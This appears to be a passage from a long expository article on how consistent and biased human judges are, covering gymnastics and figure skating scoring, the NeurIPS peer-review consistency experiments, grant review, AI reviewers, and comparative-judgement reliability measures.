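The term $\mu$ is the judge's general strictness or generosity, and $\varepsilon$ is her random error. $N$ is 1 when the judge and the gymnast have the same nationality and 0 otherwise. Since $\mu$ accounts for harshness towards everyone and random errors average out, $\beta$ measures only the bias that appears when the nationalities match, as a multiple of the typical error.

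| Discipline | Bias, all gymnasts | Bias, top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 (could be chance) |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | none detectable | none detectable |
| Trampoline | none detectable | none detectable |

Judges' bias in favor of the best male gymnasts from their own country is between 0.06 and 0.15 points, depending on the apparatus. The model also included a term for a compatriot's closest rivals, and there was no significant evidence that judges marked them down.

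Measured in points, the bias is about the same for finalists as for other gymnasts. For a man who deserves 8.0, a bias of 0.43 times the typical error is 0.10 points, and for a finalist who deserves 9.0, a bias of 0.68 times the typical error is also 0.10 points. Heiniger and Mercier interpret the higher figures for finalists as judges being more biased when the stakes are higher, but the figures are higher because the typical error is smaller. The same bias does more damage when other errors are small and the gymnasts are close.

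Judges from the same country can differ greatly in bias, which national averages don't show. In men's artistic gymnastics, South Korean judges had an average bias of 0.71 in favor of their own gymnasts, while Dutch judges averaged −0.12, so they were slightly hard on theirs. But one very biased Korean judge and two unusually harsh Dutch judges account for part of the gap, and both countries also had good judges. Some judges in the sport had a bias of two to three times the typical error, and Heiniger and Mercier think they should probably never judge again.

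The model does not identify a judge's motive. A judge who trained in the same national system as a gymnast may sincerely admire what that system teaches, and her marks would produce the same $\beta$ as open favouritism, with the same result for the athletes who lose out.

The FIG keeps compatriots off the panels for apparatus finals, so only 4 of 740 performances in these finals had a judge from the gymnast's own country. All-around finals need too many judges for that, and 330 of 1,990 performances had a compatriot judge. To test whether national bias changed the results, Heiniger and Mercier removed the compatriots' marks from the all-around finals. The order of gymnasts changed in 42% of these finals, but the medals changed in only one. The 42% overstates the effect of bias, because removing even a fair judge's marks would reorder some gymnasts with nearly equal scores.

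A 2009 study by Emerson, Seltzer and Lin found the same problem in diving at the 2000 Olympics. According to Heiniger and Mercier's summary of a 2006 paper by the economist Eric Zitzewitz, ski jumping judges partly cancelled out a colleague's favouritism, while figure skating judges reinforced it, which suggests that they were trading votes. In skating, the bias also grew with the importance of the event. Vote trading is harder to deal with than ordinary favouritism, because a median or a trimmed average protects against one biased judge but not against several who are biased in the same direction.

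### Running order and reputation

Some biases can affect a whole panel even when judges make no deals. Mercier and Heiniger's review reports that Henning Plessner found in experiments that gymnasts got better marks when they performed last than when they performed first. At the 2004 Olympics, judges were more generous to a gymnast if the previous one had done well. In figure skating, Findlay and Ste-Marie found that judges overrated skaters with a good reputation. Since every judge on a panel sees the same running order and knows which athletes are famous, the median probably contains these biases, and a judge who resisted them would get a worse marking score.

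Judges can also agree because they copy each other. When gymnastics judges could see their colleagues' marks, they moved their own towards them, which would bring the marks closer together without making them any more accurate. In an experiment on the still rings, judges also made systematic errors that depended on where they were watching from.

### What skating changed after 2002

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian pair won the figure skating gold ahead of Jamie Salé and David Pelletier of Canada. Allegations of vote swapping led to an investigation, which found the French judge guilty of misconduct. The authorities suspended her and gave the Canadians a gold medal too (Newsday, 2026).

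Two years later, the International Skating Union (ISU) replaced the old marks out of 6.0. Under the new system, each element has a base value, judges grade how well the skaters performed it, and separate component marks cover the performance as a whole. The ISU also stopped publishing which judge had given which mark, so that a judge who had promised someone a vote could no longer prove she had delivered it.

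The reform seems to have backfired. In a 2014 paper that Heiniger and Mercier cite, Zitzewitz showed that national bias and vote trading increased after the changes. The reform introduced the new scoring and anonymity together, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. But anonymity is a plausible cause, since it kept outsiders from checking individual judges. After more disputed results at the 2014 Olympics in Sochi, the ISU ended anonymous judging.

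A study found that referees in the American professional basketball league were biased against players of another race, by enough to affect results. Later research found that the bias had disappeared, probably because the first study had made it public.

### The 2026 ice dance final

Judges' marks are again published under their names, so anyone could check how each judge scored the skaters at the Winter Olympics in Milan. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance with 225.82 points, ahead of Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States with 224.39 (Daily Herald, *French duo Beaudry and Cizeron beat US stars Chock and Bates*, 2026). The dispute was about the French judge, who scored the French couple nearly eight points higher than the Americans in the free dance, the second of two rounds.

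The official sheet, ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), lists every mark from all nine judges. Adding up each judge's marks separately gives the lead that each of them gave the French couple:

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French lead (points) | +7.7 | −0.7 | +4.3 | 0.0 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −1.4 | −3.7 | +3.3 |

Judge 1 is the French judge and judge 5 is the American. Judge 4 had the Americans ahead by about 0.02 points, so The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) is right that five of the nine judges preferred them. But it also says the other three judges who preferred the French did so by a slim margin, which doesn't fit leads of 3.3 and 4.3 points.

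Even leaving out the French judge, the panel disagreed widely. The leads that the other eight judges gave the French couple have a standard deviation of about 3 points, roughly twice the 1.43 points that separated gold from silver. With that much scatter, an average of nine judges is still uncertain by about a point, which is about the size of the French couple's official lead in the free dance (0.97).

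The ISU stood by the result and pointed out that it has ways to limit the effect of differences between judges. One is a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest mark on each line of the score sheet and averages the remaining seven. It gave no protection here, as the French judge's marks moved the margin by about 1.05 points, slightly more than the 0.87 they would have moved it in a plain average. Trimming catches marks that stand out from the others on their line, and hers rarely did. Of her 24 marks for the two couples, 23 matched a mark that at least one colleague had given. Nearly all of them were defensible individually, but together they strongly favoured France.

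If we remove the French judge's free dance marks and apply the same rules to the other eight judges, the Americans win that round by about 0.1 points. The French would still have won gold, because they led by 0.46 after the rhythm dance. Newsday reports that the Americans would have won without her score, but that could only be true if her rhythm dance marks were removed too. She reportedly favoured the French by a wide margin in that round as well. If we remove the free dance marks of both the French and the American judge, the French win the free dance by about 0.7 points.

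A single event can't show whether the French judge was biased or had an unusual but honest opinion. *Newsday* reported that she had also given her compatriots unusually favourable marks at the Grand Prix Final two months earlier. Telling the two explanations apart reliably would require analysing many of her marks for French and other skaters, as Heiniger and Mercier did for gymnastics judges.

### Trimming, monitoring and cameras

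Gymnastics trims whole marks instead of single lines. With five panel judges, the highest and lowest marks are dropped and the middle three are averaged, so a judge who adds 0.15 points for a favoured gymnast can raise the result by at most 0.05. Heiniger and Mercier recommended merging the reference judges into the panel and dropping the two highest and two lowest marks. The FIG's technical coordinator was proposing both changes in 2018. Using the median would be safer still, but it produces more ties, which the FIG dislikes. Heiniger and Mercier argue that awarding two gold medals is better than letting a biased judge break the tie.

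They doubt that larger panels would help in all-around finals. The FIG already tries to use its best judges there, so the added judges might be less accurate, and more judges would be scoring gymnasts from their own country.

The FIG's monitoring program also looks for suspicious individual marks. A fixed limit would flag erratic judges constantly and precise ones almost never, even though a precise judge can be dishonest. Mercier and Heiniger therefore multiply the limit by the judge's own marking score. For a routine worth 9.0 in men's artistic gymnastics, an average judge's mark is flagged when it is more than 0.30 points from the median. For a more precise judge with a marking score of 0.6, the limit is 0.18. About 5% of marks get a flag. A flag doesn't prove cheating. Routines on which the panel disagrees widely go to video review.

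Skating followed in June 2026, when ISU (2026) announced a system that rates judges on accuracy, consistency and fairness, based on three seasons of data from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges. The ISU plans to choose World Championship judges by their rankings, starting the following season. Its officials were also due to discuss in October whether skaters should be able to challenge their marks, according to Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026).

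Monitoring could encourage judges to conform. If a judge's career depends on staying close to the panel, she has a reason to give the mark she expects from her colleagues, even when she has seen something they missed. Heiniger and Mercier already assume that judges adjust their marks to avoid standing out. A federation can reduce this pressure by comparing judges' marks with careful video reviews instead of the panel's median, but only if the reviewers don't know the original marks. Mercier and Heiniger warn that some reviewers might know those marks and might be friends with the judges they are checking.

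Cameras could provide a standard that doesn't depend on other judges. The timekeeping company Swiss Timing showed its Smart Vision system at the same ISU congress (ISU, 2026). In figure skating, the system so far supplies data about performances, and helping officials is a long-term aim.

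## Would a second committee accept the same papers?

Peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers and grant applications, can be repeated with different judges, unlike the 2026 ice dance final, because two groups of reviewers can read the same paper without knowing about each other. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran this test in 2014 and again in 2021. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so an acceptance there can matter as much as a journal publication does in other fields. The main outcome in both tests was a decision to accept or reject, not a score.

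Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They picked 10% of submissions at random and assigned each paper to two separate committees. Nearly every committee had at least three reviewers, plus an area chair who recommended a decision. The committees did not know about the experiment, and submissions had to be anonymous. When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under consideration.

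| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.

The committees agreed on 77% of papers, but about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. Of the 679 agreements, 580 were rejections. Between them the committees made 401 acceptances, and in 203 cases (50.6%) the other committee rejected the same paper. Rejections were more stable, with the other committee accepting the paper in only 14.9% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the large number of rejections that two committees would share by chance, is 0.34.

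The 580 rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, so neither committee reached a decision on them. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of submissions, but the 50.6% stays the same.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired the conference in 2014, revisit that year's experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The two committees both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101 and split on 43, or 25.9% of the 166 papers. Again, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, although with so few acceptances the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the experiments, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier, but the results show no sign of it.

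### Why the committees disagree

Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general strictness, and a remainder. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for strictness, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores comes from the remainder, which other reviewers don't share. Cortes and Lawrence call it subjective opinion, but no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so it also includes random error, such as a careless reading.

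The two committees' average scores for a paper correlated at 0.55, but under Cortes and Lawrence's model they should have correlated at about 0.75. The model predicts a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers, and averaging three reviewers removes some of their individual error. Cortes and Lawrence compared 0.55 with the single-reviewer prediction and considered it consistent with their model. Their simulation also predicted that the committees would share just over 60% of their accepted papers, but they shared half.

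One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so some of their shared opinion is counted in the model as the quality of the paper. Researchers have seen this influence in mock panels for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. According to slides published by NIH (2017), agreement between individual reviewers (measured by Krippendorff's alpha) was just 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Discussion had led reviewers to agree with the rest of their panel, but not with other panels. At NeurIPS in 2021, weeks of discussion barely changed the correlation between committees, which was 0.575 for the first scores and 0.586 for the final ones.

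### Borderline papers and top papers

Many of the 203 split papers could have gone either way. Area chairs could mark recommendations they wouldn't mind seeing changed. If a split counts as agreement when such a change would have removed it, the split rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. This count is generous because it reclassifies borderline splits but not borderline agreements.

Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the area chair or a senior colleague said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

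The committees sometimes split because one found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers for flaws it considered fatal, although one committee had wanted to accept them. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite verdicts.

The committees agreed even less about the best papers. NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for talks, called orals and spotlights. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and the other chose 25, but only 3 were on both lists. The table shows what would happen if the conference were more or less selective.

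| What the conference accepts | Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| All but the borderline posters | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| What the committees chose | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| Borderline rejections too | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

To reach the top 3%, a paper usually has to be good and be lucky enough to get reviewers who like it. A stricter cutoff requires more of that luck, which doesn't carry over to a second committee. Suppose the two committees' opinions follow bell curves and correlate at 0.55, which reproduces the 51% in the table. Then about 77% of one committee's top 3% would miss the other's top 3%, even if reviewers judge top papers as well as the rest. The observed figure is higher, at 89%, but it comes from so few papers that the difference could be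 chance.

The other committee rejected 26 of the 54 selections for talks outright, or 48%, compared with 51% for posters. Under the same assumptions, it should have rejected only about 28%, so chance is a less likely explanation for this result. Being chosen for a talk rather than a poster was therefore almost no evidence that another committee would accept the paper. Organisers also choose talks for their appeal to a broad audience, and judgments of appeal may depend on taste even more than judgments of quality do.

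### Three ethics flags in common

Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 were flagged by both, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The committees agreed on 96% of papers, but almost all of those were papers that neither had flagged, and kappa is only 0.11.

If every flag was justified and the committees worked independently, about 170 papers had problems and each committee found only about one in seven of them. Together they found 42. Alternatively, most of the flags may have been false alarms. The counts are consistent with both explanations, and reviewers were also unsure what they were supposed to flag.

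People who check AI outputs for rare safety problems face the same difficulty. Two reviewers can agree on 96% of outputs and still miss most of the dangerous ones. If only one reviewer flags an output, the other's silence is weak evidence that it is safe. A clearer definition of what to flag would probably help, but measuring how many problems reviewers miss requires some cases where the right answer is already known.

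### Co-authors disagree too

Reviewers might disagree because they spend only a few hours on a paper, whereas its authors know it thoroughly. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked researchers who had submitted several papers to NeurIPS in 2021 to rank their papers by scientific contribution. Excluding ties, two co-authors of the same two papers disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. We would see that rate if one paper really were better and each co-author independently had an 80% chance of picking it.

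Authors disagreed with the conference about as often. When it accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time.

Rastogi and colleagues suggest that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard, or even impossible. This is plausible, but co-authors may also disagree because each prefers the paper they put more work into, a reason reviewers don't have. Only about a third of the authors asked for rankings provided them, and they may not be typical. Still, the result is a problem for Weijie Su's 2021 proposal to adjust review scores to match authors' own rankings, because co-authors would often submit conflicting rankings.

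### Journals and grants

Reviewers in other fields also agree only weakly. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts from several fields. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in reviewers' ratings came from differences between the manuscripts. For studies that reported kappa, the average was 0.17. Larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that small studies were more likely to be published if they found high agreement, and that the true averages are lower. At NeurIPS, the 2021 correlation of 0.575 between committees implies a similar correlation between individual reviewers, about 0.3.

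Some studies do find high agreement. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that referees at a German medical journal agreed substantially about what to accept, but not about what to reject. That conclusion depends partly on measuring agreement with an alternative to Cohen's kappa. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union grant programme, even before they discussed the applications.

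Pier and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result for grants. They gave 25 NIH applications to 43 reviewers and found no agreement on the applications' quality. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

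But all 25 applications had already won funding, which put them in roughly the top 18%. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show that such a narrow range of quality lowers reliability and can easily produce an estimate of zero. When they analysed applications across the full range of quality, from NIH and another organisation, reliability was above 0.6. The narrow range probably doesn't explain everything, because a reliability of 0.25 for individual reviewers' scores across all applications would fall only to about 0.17 among the 18% with the best averages from three reviewers. Chance may account for much of the rest, since Pier and colleagues had only 83 ratings.

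Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average ICCs between 0.50 and 0.65. Earlier studies of individual grant reviewers mostly found between 0.15 and 0.4, so these figures, and the 0.6 from Erosheva and colleagues, may describe the average of several reviewers' scores. Only 3.1% of the variation in how far reviewers strayed from their colleagues came from stable tendencies of particular reviewers. Much more of it depended on the application, so replacing the reviewers who disagree most would achieve little. A stable score usually needs more than the three reviewers that NeurIPS aims for.

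Grant reviewers, like the NeurIPS committees, agree more about what to reject than about what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33% to 35% of the time on a top one. Reviewers with more expertise agreed no more often than others. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more.

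### Experts who are close to the topic

Experts may disagree more and still be more accurate. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) tested whether NIH reviewers judge applications better in their own area. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the design, which links almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. A reviewer counts as close to an applicant if the reviewer has cited the applicant's work in the past five years.

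Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would not separate the effect of closeness from that of quality. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones, although the two groups are similarly qualified. To measure quality, Li counted citations to related papers that the applicant published soon after the review. This works even for rejected applications, because applicants often publish the work anyway.

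A reviewer's bias helps every applicant in the reviewer's area, good or bad, while expertise helps the good applicants and hurts the weak ones. Li found both effects. In the draft, each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. But close reviewers were also better at recognising strong applications. Excluding them would reduce the quality of NIH-funded research by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The benefit of expertise only slightly outweighed the harm from bias, and citations may favour the same established topics that close reviewers do.

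### Do high scores predict citations?

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not at recognising good ones.

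The narrow range of quality that affected the NIH study matters here too. Suppose scores and citations correlate at 0.25 across all submissions. If the conference accepts the top quarter by score, the correlation will be about 0.13 among the accepted papers and 0.19 among the rejected ones. Both are within the margin of error of the real figures. Reviewers may therefore predict citations only modestly well, but equally well at every level of quality, so the data don't show that they are worse at judging good papers. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* has the same problem because it covers only funded grants.

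Answers to other questions on the 2014 review form predicted citations better. Among accepted papers, citations correlated at 0.16 with reviewers' ratings of potential impact and at 0.25 with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts more citations.

Citations are a flawed measure of quality, so these results don't show whether the committees chose the right papers. Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. They argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for those mistakes to be inconsistent, so that no particular kind of paper is always rejected.

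### Famous authors

An author's reputation can produce that kind of consistent mistake. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin tested this at a computer science conference in 2017 by sending each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies. In a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, reviewers read a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only the little-known author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only the laureate's name.

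According to The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review*, researchers put invented names on 48 NIH proposals to suggest that the applicant was a Black or white man or woman, then sent the proposals to several hundred scientists for review. The researchers found no evidence of bias by race or gender.

NeurIPS hid authors' names in 2021, so fame probably explains few of its split decisions, though reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote a paper. Bornmann and colleagues found no significant link between hiding names and agreement. Hiding names could still make verdicts fairer. It could also make them less consistent, because two reviewers who both admire a famous author will agree more often when they can see the name.

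### AI reviewers

Many reviewers now use AI, and some conferences have tried their own AI reviewers. Whether an AI reviewer agrees with human reviewers as much as they agree with each other depends on the model and on how agreement is measured.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) compares scores for 504 papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine learning conference. For each paper, it measures how close an AI reviewer and one human reviewer each came to the average of the remaining human reviewers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and the human reviewers 0.835, while GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) did worse. But cautious scores do well on this measure, so a reviewer who gave every paper the conference average could do well without reading any of them.

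Correlations avoid this problem. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI reviewers score 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15, while the correlation between different AI reviewers' scores was 0.49. These figures are rough because the sample is so small. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), which covers 50 ICLR papers, one AI model's scores correlated with the human average at 0.62 and another's at about zero.

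Other researchers have added an AI reviewer to a human panel and checked whether agreement falls. In *PRAIB* (2026), GPT-5 was the only model that kept agreement at or above the human level. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a similar test with 24 biomedical papers, in which adding GPT-5 left agreement unchanged and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it. In that test, too, the AI models agreed with each other more than the experts did.

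In pairwise judgments, an AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a test with 10 pairs of AI-written research reports and 50 people with relevant degrees. These people agreed with each other 58% of the time and with the AI judge 68% of the time. At that 58% rate, if many people judged each pair, even an AI that always sided with the majority would agree with individual people only about 70% of the time. With only 10 pairs, the 68% could easily be off by more than ten points.

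Human reviewers seem to predict accept-or-reject decisions better than AI reviewers do. Baumann and colleagues examined 8,015 ICLR papers that had both human and AI-written reviews. Average human scores ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. This comparison gives people an advantage, because most reviews were human and averaging more reviews reduces random error. *ReviewerToo* (2025) also finds that people predict decisions better, and that AI reviewers assigned different personalities can disagree substantially.

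AI reviewers also have trouble identifying the best of the accepted papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three AI models all gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. Human reviewers also rated orals above posters, but none of the models did. However, the human ratings had helped decide which papers became orals, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests that a second human committee might not have chosen the same ones.

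The high agreement between AI reviewers is a risk if they share a bias. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) provisionally summarises an experiment in which AI models favoured economics papers carrying the names of prominent men or elite institutions. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after another AI had rewritten them without improving the science. Two human committees will often disagree about such a paper, which gives organisers a reason to look again, but organisers get no such warning if AI reviewers all make the same mistake.

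## Are people more consistent when they compare than when they score?

Two reviewers who think equally well of a paper may give it a 5 and a 7 because one is stricter. Asking each of them which of two papers is better avoids this problem, because they don't have to agree on what a 7 means. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory of such comparisons in 1927, in a model with almost the same assumptions as Bradley-Terry.

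Comparison removes level noise and the effect of how widely a judge spreads her scores. It also removes part of her occasion noise, because if she is tired and harsh, she is equally harsh on both items. But it does not remove stable pattern noise, random error in her impression of each item, or any bias that all the judges share.

The gain therefore depends on how much judges differ in strictness. In Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 NeurIPS scores, these differences accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Removing them entirely would raise the expected correlation between two reviewers from 0.46 to 0.50. Organisers can also correct for strictness afterwards, as De Nicolò and Dubois did with wine scores, but that only works if each judge scores enough items to reveal her average.

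### Tests with people

*Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement* (Henkel and Hills, 2023) tested the two methods on paid online workers. About 40 workers read ten short passages, each with a comprehension question. One group saw a single answer and said whether it was correct. The other group saw two answers and said which was more correct. Accuracy was 73% for single answers and 86% for pairs, and agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66 for single answers and 0.80 for pairs. In a second task, about 250 workers judged how expressively children read aloud in 44 recordings. Alpha was 0.70 when they put each recording in one of two categories and 0.78 when they compared two recordings.

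Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the design, because every pair contained one right answer and one wrong one, so a worker who was sure about either answer also knew about the other. Under Thurstone's model, people who classify single answers correctly 73% of the time would pick the right answer from such a pair about 81% of the time, without understanding the passage any better. The rest of the gain could come from workers who were too ready to say "correct" or "incorrect" when judging single answers, an error that comparison removes. It could also be chance, since there were only ten questions.

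The workers also shared many of their mistakes. If "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts were about equally common, an alpha of 0.66 means that two workers agreed about 83% of the time. People who are right 73% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree only 61% of the time. Comparing made the workers more accurate, but they still tended to get the same questions wrong. By the same calculation, they agreed on about 90% of comparisons, while independent mistakes would have produced about 76% agreement.

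Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions described images. The participants scored ten captions from 1 to 5, then made ten comparisons between captions of different images and ten between two captions of the same image. To compare the methods, the researchers converted each person's scores into pairwise rankings, leaving out ties. Any two participants agreed, on average, on 85% of these rankings, 95% of the comparisons across images and 90% of the comparisons within an image.

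The 95% comes from easy pairs, whose captions were 2.6 points apart on average in an earlier, larger set of ratings. The 90% is better evidence that people are more consistent when they compare, because those pairs were only 1.2 points apart, slightly closer than the captions that people scored (1.4 points). But judging two captions of one image may be easier than judging captions of different images. The samples are also tiny, and the difference between 95% and 90% is two votes out of 80.

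Each comparison took 9.5 seconds, only slightly less than the 10.2 seconds per score. Minni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people took 10 seconds to compare two paintings and 27 seconds to score one.

None of these people were experts. Henkel and Hills cite research in which expert examiners, too, could be more accurate when comparing exam scripts than when marking them. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* uses 150 essays from the GCSE, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. Examiners had marked the essays out of 40 and also compared them in pairs. The main difficulty with such tests, which the paper's title raises, is that an essay usually gets one mark but may take part in 20 comparisons. Its place in the final ranking can therefore be more reliable just because more judgments went into it. A fair test would give the same experts the same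 total time for each method.

### Building a scale from comparisons

Teachers and examiners call this method comparative judgement, and some schools use it to assess writing. Researchers have also applied it to cold-brew coffee, spacecraft images and the value of Brazilian cabinet posts, which 142 legislators compared. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) collects 101 datasets from different fields and describes the usual procedure.

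Organisers choose which essays to pair, often at random. Each judge sees two essays at a time and picks the better one. A computer then fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the choices, which gives every essay a score and a standard error, which measures the score's uncertainty. The scores average about zero and show only how the essays compare with one another.

The usual measure of quality is scale separation reliability:

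$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here $SD^2$ is the variance of the essays' scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. The SSR estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each has a standard error of 0.8, the SSR is (4 − 0.64)/4, or 0.84. Researchers usually treat values above 0.7 as acceptable, above 0.8 as high and above 0.9 as very high. Kinnear and colleagues recommend requiring an SSR of at least 0.8 if it is used as a substitute for measuring agreement between judges.

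A more direct check is to split the judges into two random groups, build a separate scale from each group's choices and correlate the two scales. Researchers repeat this 100 or 1,000 times and average the correlations. This average, called split-halves reliability, tends to underestimate the reliability of the full scale because each group's scale uses only half the data.

A reliable scale takes many comparisons, which *Scale Separation Reliability* describes as an early complaint about the method. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024), No More Marking, the largest platform, asks a school with 100 essays to make 1,000 comparisons, so each essay appears in 20. Kinnear and colleagues conclude that collecting ten comparisons for every item is generally enough. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends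 41 comparisons per item, based on simulations.

With this many comparisons, a scale can be reliable even when single choices are not. The table shows three sets of essays with different spreads of true strength, measured in the units of the Bradley-Terry model. The calculation assumes that pairs are random and judges' errors are independent.

| Standard deviation of true strengths | How often two judges agree on a random pair | Comparisons per essay for a reliability of 0.8 |
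|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | about 10 |
| 1 | 64% | about 20 |
| 0.5 | 55% | about 70 |

All three scales are equally reliable, but on the last one, two judges agree on a pair only slightly more often than they would by chance. We can therefore learn very little from an SSR of 0.8 about whether we can trust one person's verdict on one pair. To find that out, researchers need to give the same pair to a second judge, or to the same judge again.

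### How choosing pairs cleverly inflates reliability

Judges learn little from comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one, so adaptive comparative judgement, which the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed, uses earlier results to pair essays that seem close in quality. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of 0.97 for 564 essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners. Supporters of the method have contrasted values like this with 0.6 to 0.7 for ordinary marking.

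But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed that the method can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data. Suppose all the essays are equally good and judges choose between them by flipping coins. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other lucky winners. It wins about half of these comparisons, and because its opponents have high scores, its own score stays high. With random pairs, it would face average essays instead, win about half of those comparisons, and its score would fall back towards the average. Adaptive pairing preserves the effect of early luck, which spreads the scores out and raises the $SD^2$ in the formula.

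Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello later measured the inflation on the 150 GCSE essays. One set of examiners compared adaptively chosen pairs and another compared random pairs. The adaptive scale had a reported reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 when Bramley and Vitello corrected it using comparisons of every possible pair within a subset of the essays. The scale from random pairs had a reliability of 0.72 but correlated slightly better with outside measures, so the adaptive scale was apparently no more valid.

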